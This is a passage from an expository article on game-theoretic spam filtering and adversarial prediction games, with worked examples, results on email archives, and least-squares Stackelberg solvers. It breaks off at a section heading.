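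Brückner and Scheffer also write w as a weighted sum of the training messages. The scores and ‖w‖² then depend only on how similar each pair of messages is, so the number of unknowns no longer depends on the number of features. With 400 messages, there are 800 unknowns. The learner needs only the filter, so the disguised messages never have to be written out. But Brückner concedes that most of the thesis's methods still take a lot of computation, and that some could not directly handle the millions of emails that real filters learn from.

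### Linear loss and the case for small weights

The simplest loss for the data generator is the score itself, ℓ = w·zᵢ, whatever the label. This suits a sender who only wants the message delivered and expects a high score to make that unlikely. The slope ℓ′ is always 1, so τᵢ has the closed form −(n/ρ)cᵢ. With equal weights cᵢ = 1/n, every τᵢ is −1/ρ and every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ.

Suppose a filter uses two features, how often "offer" and "meeting" each occur per hundred words. Their weights are 1 and −1, so ‖w‖² = 2. A spam message with values 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.3, and the filter blocks it. If ρ = 4, the sender moves the message by −w/4, to 0.55 and 0.75. The score falls by 2/4 = 0.5 to −0.2, and the filter delivers the message. Ignoring the common factor 1/n, the sender's loss falls by 0.5 and the change costs (4/2)(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.25. A change twice as large would reduce the loss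 by 1 but also cost 1, leaving the sender no better off than with the original.

If the learner doubles both weights, the filter's decisions on unaltered mail stay the same. The spam message's score doubles to 0.6, but ‖w‖² quadruples to 8, so the score falls by 2 instead of 0.5 and ends at −1.4. If the learner halves the original weights instead, the message starts at 0.15 and falls by only 0.125 to 0.025, so the filter still blocks it.

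So besides guarding against chance patterns in old mail, the learner has a strategic reason to keep the weights small: each unit of change then lowers the score by less, which makes manipulation less rewarding. If the learner multiplies the original weights by k, the message's final score is 0.3k − 0.5k². This is highest at k = 0.3, so shrinking the weights further would lower the score.

This advantage exists only if the sender cares about the score itself. A spammer who just wants the message to arrive would treat a filter and its half-sized copy the same, since any disguise that gets past one also gets past the other. The score is a reasonable stand-in for the sender's interests if a high score makes delivery less likely without ruling it out, as when the provider combines it with other evidence.

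If the learner uses the hinge loss, the linear game becomes the support vector machine (SVM) with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor had used in 2003 to categorise Chinese documents. An ordinary SVM is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), plus a penalty on large weights. This loss is zero if all spam scores at least 1 and all legitimate mail at most −1. In the game, every score will later fall by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ, so the learner needs old spam to score at least 1 + κ and old legitimate mail at most −1 + κ. In the example, κ = 0.5, so the thresholds are 1.5 and −0.5. Brückner and Scheffer find the larger margin for spam intuitive, because spam varies a lot and legitimate mail hardly changes. As ρ increases, κ shrinks towards zero and the method approaches the ordinary SVM.

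The linear game also shows how a solver can converge to the wrong local minimum. Let ρ be 4 again, and suppose there is a single legitimate message with one feature, x = 1. After the sender's response, the score is w − w²/4. It is highest at w = 2, where it equals 1 and the filter blocks the message. A smaller weight lowers the score, but so does a larger one, because it gives the sender more reason to change the message. At w = 6 the score is −3. A solver that starts just above 2 will therefore increase the weight, even though the feature is no sign of spam.

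### Logistic loss

Under linear loss, every message changes by the same amount, even legitimate mail that was never at risk of being blocked. Brückner and Scheffer therefore also used the logistic loss, ℓ = log(1 + eˢ), where s is the score after the change. Its slope, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones, so senders change blocked mail almost as much as under linear loss but barely change mail that is clearly legitimate.

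With ‖w‖² = 2, ρ = 4 and equal weights, the new score solves

s = w·x − 0.5/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

A message that scores 5 falls by 0.49, and one that scores −5 falls by only 0.003. The spam message with a score of 0.3 ends at 0.04, so it stays blocked, whereas it gets through in the linear version of the same game. The choice of loss can determine whether a borderline message gets through, and the learner must make that choice without being able to observe the sender's payoffs.

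The senders' loss does not depend on the label. In the model, senders leave most legitimate mail unchanged because it already has a low score and they have little to gain from changing it. They do change a legitimate newsletter that the filter blocks by mistake, which is realistic because newsletter senders have to avoid looking like spammers. This change also helps the learner.

The logistic loss is less convincing for messages that cannot get past the filter. A message that scores 5 receives the largest change of the three but is still blocked at 4.5. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer would send such a message unchanged if no disguise was worth making. A smooth convex loss cannot represent this behaviour, because its slope never decreases as the score rises.

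### Worst-case loss

The game is nearly zero-sum when the data generator's loss is the negative of the learner's, ℓ = −L, and cᵢ = bᵢ. The senders then want the filter to make errors in either direction. Only the manipulation cost and the learner's regulariser keep the game from being exactly zero-sum.

Theorem 1 does not apply here, because −L is not convex if L is convex, unless L is a straight line. But there is another shortcut. Each sender looks for the version of the message that does the learner the most harm, after subtracting the cost of the change. Brückner shows that this is equivalent to giving each message a fixed budget, so that the sender picks the most harmful point within a certain distance of xᵢ. The learner then minimises

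Σ bᵢ max L(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the maximum is over all zᵢ within that distance. With the hinge loss, this is a form of the SVM for invariances, a method that Teo, Globerson and colleagues published in 2007. It trains a classifier to withstand given changes to its inputs.

If the distance is r, the sender can change the score by up to r‖w‖. Suppose r is about 0.35, the distance the spam message moved in the linear example, so that r‖w‖ = 0.5. The spam message falls from 0.3 to −0.2 as before. But the worst case also assumes that legitimate senders rewrite their messages to look like spam, so a legitimate message with a score of −0.3 rises to 0.2 and the filter blocks it. Under linear loss, it would have fallen to −0.8.

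This makes Brückner and Scheffer's case against zero-sum models concrete. A learner who guards against sabotage that nobody has a reason to commit may block less spam. But a learner can assume the worst case for spam only. The version of the SVM for invariances that Brückner tested did this by removing words from spam and leaving legitimate mail alone, so the complaint about legitimate mail does not apply to it.

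A fixed budget also removes the strategic reason to keep the weights small. Doubling the weights doubles ‖w‖, so the score and the amount by which the sender can lower it both double, and the decision stays the same. The quadratic effect appears only when the sender chooses how much to change and is penalized for larger changes.

### Why the learner should lead

Brückner and Scheffer had earlier built a filter based on the Nash equilibrium. That solution requires a single equilibrium that both sides play, and it is safe only if the spammer knows nothing about the learner's chosen filter. A spammer who can send test messages violates the second condition.

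The Stackelberg game assumes less about the spammer than Brückner's Nash game, in which both players must know both cost functions and settle on the same equilibrium without communicating. In the Stackelberg game, only the learner needs to know both functions. The spammer sees the filter and minimises its own cost. There may be several Stackelberg equilibria, but the learner's cost is the same in all of them, so the learner can choose any one.

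Under the conditions of Theorem 1, leading can also lower the learner's cost relative to a Nash equilibrium, and never raises it if the learner commits optimally. Suppose that w* and z* form a Nash equilibrium. If the learner commits to w*, the data generator responds with z*, because Theorem 1 leaves it only one best response. The learner's cost is then the same as in the equilibrium, and a different commitment may lower it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions change the data, describes the first move as an advantage in Stackelberg games generally, but matching pennies is a counterexample.

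This guarantee applies only to the cost θ₁ on the altered training messages, and only if the solver finds the global optimum and ρ and ℓ are correct. It doesn't cover errors on next month's mail. If the solver stops at a poor local minimum, the resulting filter may do worse than the Nash filter. If the learner is wrong about ρ, it will also misjudge the sender's response. In the linear example, a sender with ρ = 1 lowers the score by 2 instead of 0.5.

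### What senders can see and change

A filter built on the assumption that spammers see all its weights may be more defensive than necessary, but the learner can also lose if the spammer sees too little. In the word-or-link game, the link filter was the better commitment only because the spammer noticed it and stopped disguising words. Small weights also help only if the spammer notices them. A spammer who doesn't notice that the learner has halved the weights will keep making the same large changes, which will still get the message through.

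The model treats all senders as one player. Because the data generator's cost has a separate part for each message, a single player who minimises the total makes the same choices as n senders who each minimise their own part. The weights cᵢ allow some senders to have more at stake than others. The model leaves out any effect of one sender on another. For example, spammers who all adopt "v1agra" make the spelling useless for one another, and they may compete for the same readers. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) studies a game in which several learners lead at once and a single attacker responds, which reduces to a game of simultaneous moves among the learners.

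A more serious problem is that emails cannot change by fractions of a word. The features in the linear example were frequencies, so a value of 0.55 made sense, but a message without the word "offer" would end up with −0.25 occurrences per hundred words. Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on vectors that only record whether each word is present. There are finitely many such vectors, so the condition that every point in the continuous space corresponds to a message fails. Brückner counts "word additions" by summing increases in feature values, so ten increases of 0.1 count as one added word.

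The squared distance encourages such changes. Changing a hundred features by 0.1 each adds the same squared distance as changing one feature by 1. If all the features have a weight of −1, the hundred small changes lower the score by 10, while the single large one lowers it by 1. The best response in Theorem 1 therefore changes every word with a nonzero weight, most of them very slightly. A real spammer incurs a penalty for each word and adds a few strong ones, as in the model of Dalvi and colleagues. Using whole words would bring back the kinks that Theorem 1 removes, and later models with word changes use other methods.

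Distance between word counts is also a poor measure of whether a message still works as spam. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give the example of a spam message that reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Changing it to "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it" got it past a simple filter. They represented both versions with Google's language model BERT, which gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means the same direction. A string of random letters had a similarity of only 0.735 to the original, but did even better against the filter. A spammer who could change the message without restriction would send the random letters, even though nobody would click on them.

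Benfield and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose only among messages above a minimum similarity. Theorem 1 does not apply under this limit, because the allowed messages do not form a convex set and the adversary can have several equally good choices. The pessimistic rule for ties then matters again, and the learner's problem is harder. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) studies such problems and uses spam filtering as a test case.

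Some evidence suggests that dropping the assumption of a single best response helps. In their 2024 paper, Benfield and colleagues had the adversary choose how often each word appears in newly generated spam. They trained on the oldest 2,000 messages of an archive covering 1993 to 2007 and tested on later years. From 2003 on, their filter beat the Stackelberg prediction game every year with at least one of seven settings for the amount of generated spam. On a set of fake and genuine Amazon reviews, the older model was better from 2004 to 2006. The new one matched or beat it from 2007 with at least one setting, and beat it with every setting from 2012 to 2014. In the 2025 paper, the older model was again generally weaker on email, except in 2006, and barely beat an ordinary filter on the reviews.

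These comparisons overstate how well the new models would perform in practice, because a provider cannot know in advance which setting will work best in a given year. The 2024 model was also very sensitive to where the solver started. Its results were most consistent when the adversary began with a sample of real messages and modified those, much as every sender does in the Stackelberg prediction game.

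## Tests on four email archives, and the rival Nash filter

Brückner and Scheffer tested the Stackelberg filters on archives of real email. The closest competitor came from their own earlier work on a game in which the learner and the senders choose at the same time. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) introduced this Nash prediction game. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) corrected its theory and tested it on the same archives.

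### The Nash prediction game

The players have the same costs θ₁ and θ₂ as in the Stackelberg game, but the solution is a Nash equilibrium. The learner treats the disguised messages as fixed and picks the best weights for them. It does not consider that other weights would change the disguises, so it lacks the Stackelberg learner's strategic reason to keep the weights small.

If the losses are smooth and convex and both players' options are bounded, at least one equilibrium exists. There may be several, and the two players may then aim at different ones.

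Suppose the only email is a legitimate newsletter, and the only feature is how far its use of a certain word lies above or below average. The newsletter starts at 0. The learner and the sender both have a logistic loss and want a low score, and λ = ρ = 0.2. In one Nash equilibrium, the word has a weight of 1.18 and the newsletter moves to −1.18. In another, the weight is −1.18 and the newsletter moves to 1.18. (In a third, both stay at 0.) In each of the first two, the score is −1.39 and the newsletter arrives. But if the learner plays the first equilibrium and the sender plays the second, the score is +1.39, and the filter blocks a message that both players wanted to get through. The learner's loss on the newsletter is then 1.61 instead of 0.22, and it can grow without limit as λ and ρ get smaller. This mismatch cannot happen in the Stackelberg game, because the sender sees the weight before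 writing.

### When there is only one equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues proved that the game with logistic losses has exactly one equilibrium if

λρ ≥ n Σ bᵢcᵢ.

With equal weights, bᵢ = cᵢ = 1/n, the right side is 1, so the product of the two regularisation parameters must be at least 1. If both parameters are large, the filter's weights stay small and the messages change little, so the players' reactions cannot reinforce each other enough to sustain a second equilibrium. If the spammer can change messages with little penalty (small ρ), the learner must regularise more to meet the condition. If both players care mostly about the same few messages, the sum grows and the condition becomes stricter.

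The proof also requires the two losses to have the same curvature at every score. Logistic losses satisfy this condition. For a spam message with score s, the learner's loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) and the sender's is log(1 + eˢ), and both have the second derivative 1/[(1 + eˢ)(1 + e⁻ˢ)]. For legitimate mail, the two losses are identical. But a real spammer's loss may not curve the same way as the learner's. Brückner and colleagues call the requirement a crucial restriction, which the Stackelberg theorem does not impose.

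The 2009 paper had already claimed a uniqueness result, but Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, found a flaw in the proof. The argument concerns a matrix J that records how the slopes of the players' costs change when either player acts differently. If J is positive definite everywhere, meaning that vᵀJv is positive for every nonzero vector v, there is only one equilibrium. The old proof split J into two matrices and showed that the eigenvalues of each have positive real parts. But the sum of two such matrices can have a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum, with rows (2, 10) and (10, 2), has eigenvalues 12 and −8.

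Having "unproven" the earlier claim, as they put it, Brückner and colleagues instead wrote J as a sum of three matrices. If λρ is large enough, none of the three contributes a negative amount to vᵀJv and one always contributes a positive amount, so vᵀJv is positive for every nonzero v.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the newsletter example, the extra equilibria appear only if λρ is below 1/4. Brückner and colleagues found a similar pattern on real mail when they ran two solvers from random starting points. Both solvers reached the same filter whenever λρ was at least 1, and also when it was 1/4. At much smaller values, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

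### Four archives of old mail

The 2011 and 2012 tests used the same four archives, in which 65% to 77% of the messages are spam.

| Archive | Emails | Features | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' mail at an email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, plus spam from Bruce Guenter's spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
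| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

For each archive, Brückner and Scheffer drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 emails and trained every filter on those 400 messages. They tested the filters on all the later mail, split into 20 consecutive blocks, and repeated the procedure with 20 different draws.

The tests used the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure performance. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter blocks. If both are 0.9, the F-measure is also 0.9, but if precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, it is only 0.67.

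The F-measure gives high scores even to filters that block too much. A filter that blocked every email would have an F-measure between 0.79 and 0.87 on these archives, because most of the mail is spam. Suppose 700 of 1,000 messages are spam. One filter catches 595 of them and blocks 15 legitimate messages, for an F-measure of 0.908. Another catches 644 and blocks 36 legitimate messages, for an F-measure of 0.933. Under the payoffs of Dalvi and colleagues, with a penalty of 10 for each blocked legitimate message, the first filter scores 625 points and the second 492.

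### Wins and losses

For each block of mail, Brückner and Scheffer compared every pair of filters with a paired t-test over the 20 draws. They counted a win for a filter if its F-measure was significantly higher at the 5% level. Four archives with 20 blocks each give 80 comparisons per pair. The table below shows wins and losses in the 2011 tests for the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss and for the Nash filter.

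| Opponent | Logistic Stackelberg filter | Nash filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69:6 | 72:0 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57:5 | 72:0 |
| SVM for invariances | 30:18 | 40:6 |
| Stackelberg filter with worst-case loss | 48:9 | 57:2 |
| Stackelberg filter with linear loss | 23:10 | 33:17 |

Both game-based filters clearly beat the two ordinary ones. The Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and lost in 14, and the other 50 showed no significant difference. Brückner and Scheffer emphasise that the logistic Stackelberg filter had more wins than losses against every other method. But the Nash filter won more often than the Stackelberg filter against each of the five opponents both faced, so the tests give no reason to prefer the Stackelberg filter.

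The low rank of the worst-case filter fits the argument that spammers are not trying to do the filter as much harm as possible. The worst-case filter still beat logistic regression 29 to 0, so even an exaggerated model of the adversary worked better than not modeling one.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because neighbouring blocks contain similar mail and all the filters for an archive learned from the same 4,000 emails, so a filter that wins in one month is likely to win in the next. The counts also don't show how large the differences were, and they depend on details of the set-up. In 2011, logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44 to 6, but in the 2012 tests on the same archives, the support vector machine won 40 to 2.

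The main result held when Brückner repeated the Stackelberg tests for the thesis. The logistic version beat the support vector machine 63 to 5 and logistic regression 68 to 5. Brückner and colleagues also built a Nash version of the support vector machine, with a smoothed loss. It won 74 to 2 against an ordinary filter with the same loss, so the choice of loss does not explain the advantage.

Some or all of the gain may come simply from blocking more borderline messages. The filters learned from samples that were half spam and then faced mail that was about two-thirds to three-quarters spam. A learner that expects spam scores to fall after training will tend to block more borderline messages, and this improves the F-measure when most mail is spam. Neither round of tests included an ordinary filter with a lower threshold, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on modelling the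 game.

### How much the modelled spammer rewrites

The Stackelberg game also predicts how senders will change their mail. With the logistic loss and ρ = 4, the modelled sender adds 14.6 words to the average spam message and removes 17.6. The average legitimate message gains 1.4 words and loses 1.6. At ρ = 64, legitimate mail does not change, while spam gains 7.1 words and loses 8.7. At ρ = 1,024, even spam gains less than one word and loses less than one.

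Brückner and Scheffer take this as a sign that the model is realistic, since few legitimate senders write with the filter in mind. The model allowed legitimate mail to change as much as spam. But the result follows from the choice of the logistic loss, not from observing what senders did.

The size of the predicted changes is also hard to check. In the Nash game with logistic losses, the modelled spammer adds 8.6 words per message on the mailing-list archive and 24.3 on the researchers' own mail, although ρ is 8 in both. The learner's constant λ differs between the archives, and a filter with larger weights gives spammers more reason to change their messages. The word counts are sums of fractional changes.

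### A test with a simulated spammer

To test the filters against senders who follow the model, Brückner and colleagues computed the spammer's side of the Nash equilibrium and applied it to emails. The learner and the simulated senders each used their own sample of 400 old messages. The table shows the average F-measure over 100 repetitions.

| Archive | Unchanged mail: ordinary filter | Unchanged mail: Nash filter | Transformed mail: ordinary filter | Transformed mail: Nash filter |
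|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The ordinary filter here is logistic regression. On the provider's mail, its F-measure falls by 0.045 when senders transform their messages, while the Nash filter does equally well on transformed and unchanged mail. But the Nash filter scores 0.033 lower than logistic regression on unchanged mail and only 0.013 higher on transformed mail. If the learner wants the highest average F-measure, the Nash filter is worth using on this archive only if the probability of transformed mail is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, where it scores 0.003 lower on unchanged mail and 0.018 higher on transformed mail, the threshold is about 14%.

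The test probably makes the ordinary filter look better than it is, because the simulated spammer plays the equilibrium response, which targets the Nash filter's weights. A spammer who could see the ordinary filter would target its weights instead and would probably get more spam through.

It also favors the Nash filter, because the spammer behaves exactly as the learner assumed. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) addressed this second problem in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*. They extended the Nash game so that each player chooses a probability distribution, and the filter and the changes to the data are drawn from these at random. An attacker who does not know the exact filter has to make more changes to reach the same success rate. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malware, their filters balanced detected attacks and false alarms better than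 earlier secure classifiers, even when the attacks differed from those assumed in the design.

### Was the later spam a response to filters?

The ordinary filter did better than the Nash filter on unchanged mail, but usually did worse on real mail from later months. The later mail must therefore have differed from the training mail in a way that favoured the Nash filter. The results on the TREC archive fit this explanation. That archive covers only three months, so its mail had little time to change, and the game-based filters had almost no advantage on it.

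Some of the change was probably adaptation. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) tracked spam from Guenter's trap and legitimate mail over ten quarters. In the feature it plots as representative, the values for spam moved steadily towards those for legitimate mail, which hardly changed. Spammers trying to get past filters would produce this pattern.

But spam also changes because spammers find new things to sell. Brückner tested several methods that use the new mail, without labels, to give more weight in training to old emails that resemble it. The mailing-list archive was the only one where any of these methods significantly improved on ordinary logistic regression. Brückner suspects that new campaigns explain the lack of improvement on the others. If the old spam advertises watches and the new spam advertises drugs, no reweighting of the old messages will help.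 The game-based filters have a related weakness, because they represent future spam as old spam with some words changed.

Whatever caused the changes, the spammers in these archives were trying to get past other filters. The game-based filters held up better on later mail, but the tests don't measure how they would do against spammers who had studied them. No spammer in the archives reacted to the Stackelberg filter's weights, so a near tie of 16:14 is unsurprising, and the tests can't settle whether the learner gains by moving first.

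Brückner and his co-authors report no results from a live deployment of the game-based filters, although Brückner had an unusually good opportunity to test them. He co-developed the content filter of the German web host STRATO, which processed several hundred million emails a day, according to his Berlin Buzzwords speaker profile, *Michael Brückner*. STRATO also paid for his doctoral research, and in his thesis he thanks the company for the chance to put findings into practice.

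### Training data, tuning and speed

The filters in these tests were trained on very few emails. When Brückner and Scheffer varied the number from 50 to 3,200 on the provider's archive, the game-based filters' advantage was largest with few emails and shrank as the number grew. A large provider has millions of labelled messages and retrains its filter, whereas the filters in the tests were applied to up to seven years of new mail without an update. The results are most relevant to someone with a small sample who cannot retrain often.

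The learner also needs a value for ρ, the constant that sets the spammer's manipulation cost. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by training on 400 of the oldest 2,000 emails and testing different values on 400 of the next 2,000, hoping that senders had already adapted a little between the two periods. ρ had almost no effect on the F-measure for the held-out emails, but it mattered considerably for the mail that came afterwards. They could estimate the learner's own constant λ this way, but concluded that ρ is difficult to estimate without labelled future mail or other knowledge of the spammer. They fixed ρ at 8 for the logistic Nash filter in all later experiments.

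This finding also casts doubt on the 2011 tuning, in which Brückner and Scheffer chose both constants by five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the 400 messages and checking on the remaining fifth. All the messages came from the same period, so they contained even less information about how spammers would respond to a new filter. The value this procedure picks for ρ can hardly be an estimate of the spammer's real costs. Later models represent the learner's uncertainty about these costs as a probability distribution.

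The game-based filters take much longer to train than an ordinary filter. One of the two Nash solvers computes both players' best responses in every round and moves part of the way towards them. It needs only a few rounds, but each involves solving several optimisation problems, and training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter. The other solver avoids these inner problems but often needs several thousand rounds. Among the Stackelberg filters, the one with linear loss was the fastest to train because a formula gives the senders' response. Much faster methods now exist for games with squared losses, including the one in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*.

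## The least-squares game and its exact solution

A solver for the Stackelberg prediction game can stop at a poor local minimum. *Optimal learning from verified training data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) presents a version of the game that avoids this problem. In this version, both players use squared error, and the learner predicts a number instead of choosing between two classes. In the paper's main example, a health insurer estimates customers' medical costs, and customers fake details on the application form to get a lower quote.

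The insurer first pays to verify a small sample of applications. For each one, it knows the true features x, the true cost y and the prediction the customer would like, which we call z from here on. The insurer fits the weights w to the sample and commits to them. Later customers see the weights and alter their forms, which changes x to x̂.

### The manipulated prediction

A customer with true features x submits the x̂ that minimises

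(w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where γ sets the manipulation cost. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

x̂ = x − (w·x̂ − z)w/γ.

As in Brückner and Scheffer's game, the change is along w. Taking the product of both sides with w, and writing s for the new prediction w·x̂, gives s = w·x − (s − z)‖w‖²/γ. Solving for s,

s = (w·x + z‖w‖²/γ) / (1 + ‖w‖²/γ).

With α = ‖w‖²/γ, the resulting prediction is a weighted average of the honest prediction w·x, with weight 1/(1 + α), and the customer's target z, with weight α/(1 + α). A larger ‖w‖ or a smaller γ moves the prediction closer to z.

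Suppose there is one feature, with x = 2, w = 1, z = 0 and γ = 1. Then α = 1, and the prediction falls halfway to the target, from 2 to 1. The customer submits x̂ = 1, for a total loss of 1 + 1 = 2. The loss would be 4 if the customer submitted the true value, x̂ = 2, or moved the prediction all the way to the target by submitting x̂ = 0.

The learner can allow for manipulation when choosing the weight. If the true value is y = 0.8, a weight of 0.4 would give the correct prediction for an honest customer, but manipulation lowers the prediction to 0.69. A weight of 0.5 would predict 1 for an honest customer, which manipulation lowers to the true value of 0.8.

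This example also shows why the learner's problem is hard. The manipulated prediction is 2w/(1 + w²), which peaks at w = 1 and then falls, so w = 2 also gives 0.8. The weights in between are worse, so the learner's objective is not convex. A solver that starts at w = −2 makes the weight more and more negative, and the squared error falls from 2.56 towards 0.64 without reaching zero.

### Bisection and the S-lemma

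Let X be the matrix with one verified example per row, and let y and z now be the lists of all true values and targets. The total squared error after manipulation is a ratio N/D, with

N = ‖Xw + αz − (1 + α)y‖² and D = (1 + α)².

Treating α as a separate unknown makes N and D quadratic but adds the constraint α = ‖w‖²/γ to the learner's problem.

Bishop and colleagues find the learner's lowest possible error by bisection. The learner can achieve an error below a guess q if N − qD is negative for some w and α that satisfy the constraint. The lowest error lies between 0 and ‖y‖², the error when all weights are zero. The algorithm tests the midpoint of this range, keeps the half that contains the lowest error, and repeats. It reaches a tolerance of ε after about log₂(2‖y‖²/ε) steps.

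Suppose the true value in the example is 2 instead of 0.8. The range is then 0 to 4, and the first guess is 2. The learner can beat it with w = 1, which gives a prediction of 1 and an error of 1. The next guess is 1, which no weight can beat. Proving that no weight can beat it means ruling out every point on the curve α = w², which is not a convex set, so standard convex methods do not apply.

The S-lemma solves this problem. Let f and h be quadratic functions, where h is not linear and takes both positive and negative values. Then f is nonnegative wherever h = 0 if and only if there is a number λ such that f + λh is nonnegative everywhere. The "if" direction is obvious because λh vanishes where h = 0. The lemma is useful because of the converse, which lets us replace a condition on a curved set with one on the whole space.

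In the example, f = N − D = 4(w − 1 − α)² − (1 + α)² and h = w² − α. At w = 2 and α = 1, which is not on the curve, f is −4. But with λ = 4,

f + 4h = 8(w − (1 + α)/2)² + (α − 1)².

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so no weight has an error below 1. The sum is zero only at α = 1 and w = 1, so this choice minimizes the error.

With many features, a computer has to search for λ. A quadratic function is never negative if and only if the symmetric matrix M of its coefficients is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv is at least zero for every vector v. Positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, and λ enters M linearly. An optimisation problem with a linear objective and a constraint of this kind is a semidefinite program, for which standard solvers find the global optimum. Bishop and colleagues solve one such program for every guess.

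### One program instead of thirty

*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that q also enters the matrix linearly. A solver can therefore treat q as another unknown and find the largest q for which some λ makes N − qD + λh nonnegative everywhere. That q is the lowest error the learner can achieve. One semidefinite program replaces about 30 of nearly the same size.

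With n features, the matrix has n + 2 rows, and each step of the solver takes time proportional to n³. Wang and colleagues found coordinates in which every entry is zero except those on the diagonal and in the last row and column. The condition on the whole matrix then splits into small conditions, roughly one per feature. This gives a second-order cone program, which takes time proportional to n per step. Finding the coordinates requires a spectral decomposition, which calculates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a large matrix, before the solver can start.

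### Least squares on a sphere

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed this step as well. They replaced w and α with

w̃ = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

These always satisfy ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1, so each choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The manipulated prediction also becomes linear in the new unknowns:

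s = (√γ/2) w̃·x + (1 + α̃)z/2.

The learner now has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere. The change of variables is the stereographic projection, which mapmakers use to flatten a globe. Zero weights map to the south pole, and the weights grow without bound as the point approaches the north pole.

In the example with y = 0.8, the prediction is w̃. The two solutions, w = 0.5 and w = 2, become the points (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6) on a circle. The solver that started at w = −2 now starts at (−0.8, 0.6). It passes over the north pole and reaches (0.8, 0.6), a correct solution, instead of diverging to infinity.

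Least squares on a sphere is still not convex, but it is closely related to the trust-region subproblem, which already had efficient methods. Wang and colleagues tested two solvers. The first, a Lanczos method, uses the data matrix only to multiply vectors, so it can skip the zeros in the data. The second moves across the sphere using gradients and curvature. It was slower and does not guarantee a global optimum.

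In April 2026, *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* introduced a third solver, which uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM keeps two copies of the solution, one that fits the data and one that lies on the sphere, and gradually pulls them together. The paper argues that any point the method converges to is globally optimal. But the argument relies on the KKT conditions, which the point (−1, 0) in the example satisfies despite having the largest error on the circle. On real datasets, the solver's error was within 0.01% of the cone program's.

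### Running times

The table shows times in seconds on artificial data. The times for the cone program include the spectral decomposition. In the sparse problems, one entry in 10,000 is nonzero.

| Test | Examples × features | Bisection | Single program | Cone program | Lanczos | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, dense | 1,000 × 2,000 | 7,496 | 178 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2021, dense | 3,000 × 6,000 | – | 8,769 | 13 | – | – |
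| 2022, dense | 5,000 × 10,000 | – | – | 95 | 1.6 | – |
| 2022, sparse | 15,000 × 30,000 | – | – | 991 | 0.04 | – |
| 2026, dense | 5,000 × 10,000 | – | – | 27 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| 2026, sparse | 15,000 × 30,000 | – | – | 342 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The 2021 paper reports that the cone program is up to 20,000 times faster than bisection. That figure comes from the first row and excludes the spectral decomposition, which took longer than the cone program. With both steps included, the speedup is about 9,700 times, which reduces the running time from two hours to less than a second.

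The 2022 paper reports that the Lanczos method gave a further speedup of more than 26,000 times on the sparse problem, where each example has only about three nonzero features. The speedup was 637 times with about 300 nonzero features per example and 61 times on the dense problem. When the 2026 paper timed both methods again on a sparse problem of the same size, the speedup was only about 250 times. The Lanczos method took 36 times as long as in 2022, even on a newer computer, so the exact ratios probably depend a lot on software and settings. ADMM was the fastest in that test, but with 90,000 examples it took 9.0 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the Lanczos method.

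The real datasets were much smaller, so the speedups were smaller too. The cone program was about 40 times faster than bisection on records of 1,338 insurance customers, about 500 times faster on 372 residential buildings with 107 features, and about 1,000 times faster on 52,397 blog posts with 281 features. Even the largest artificial problems had about a tenth as many features as Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters.

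### Prediction errors

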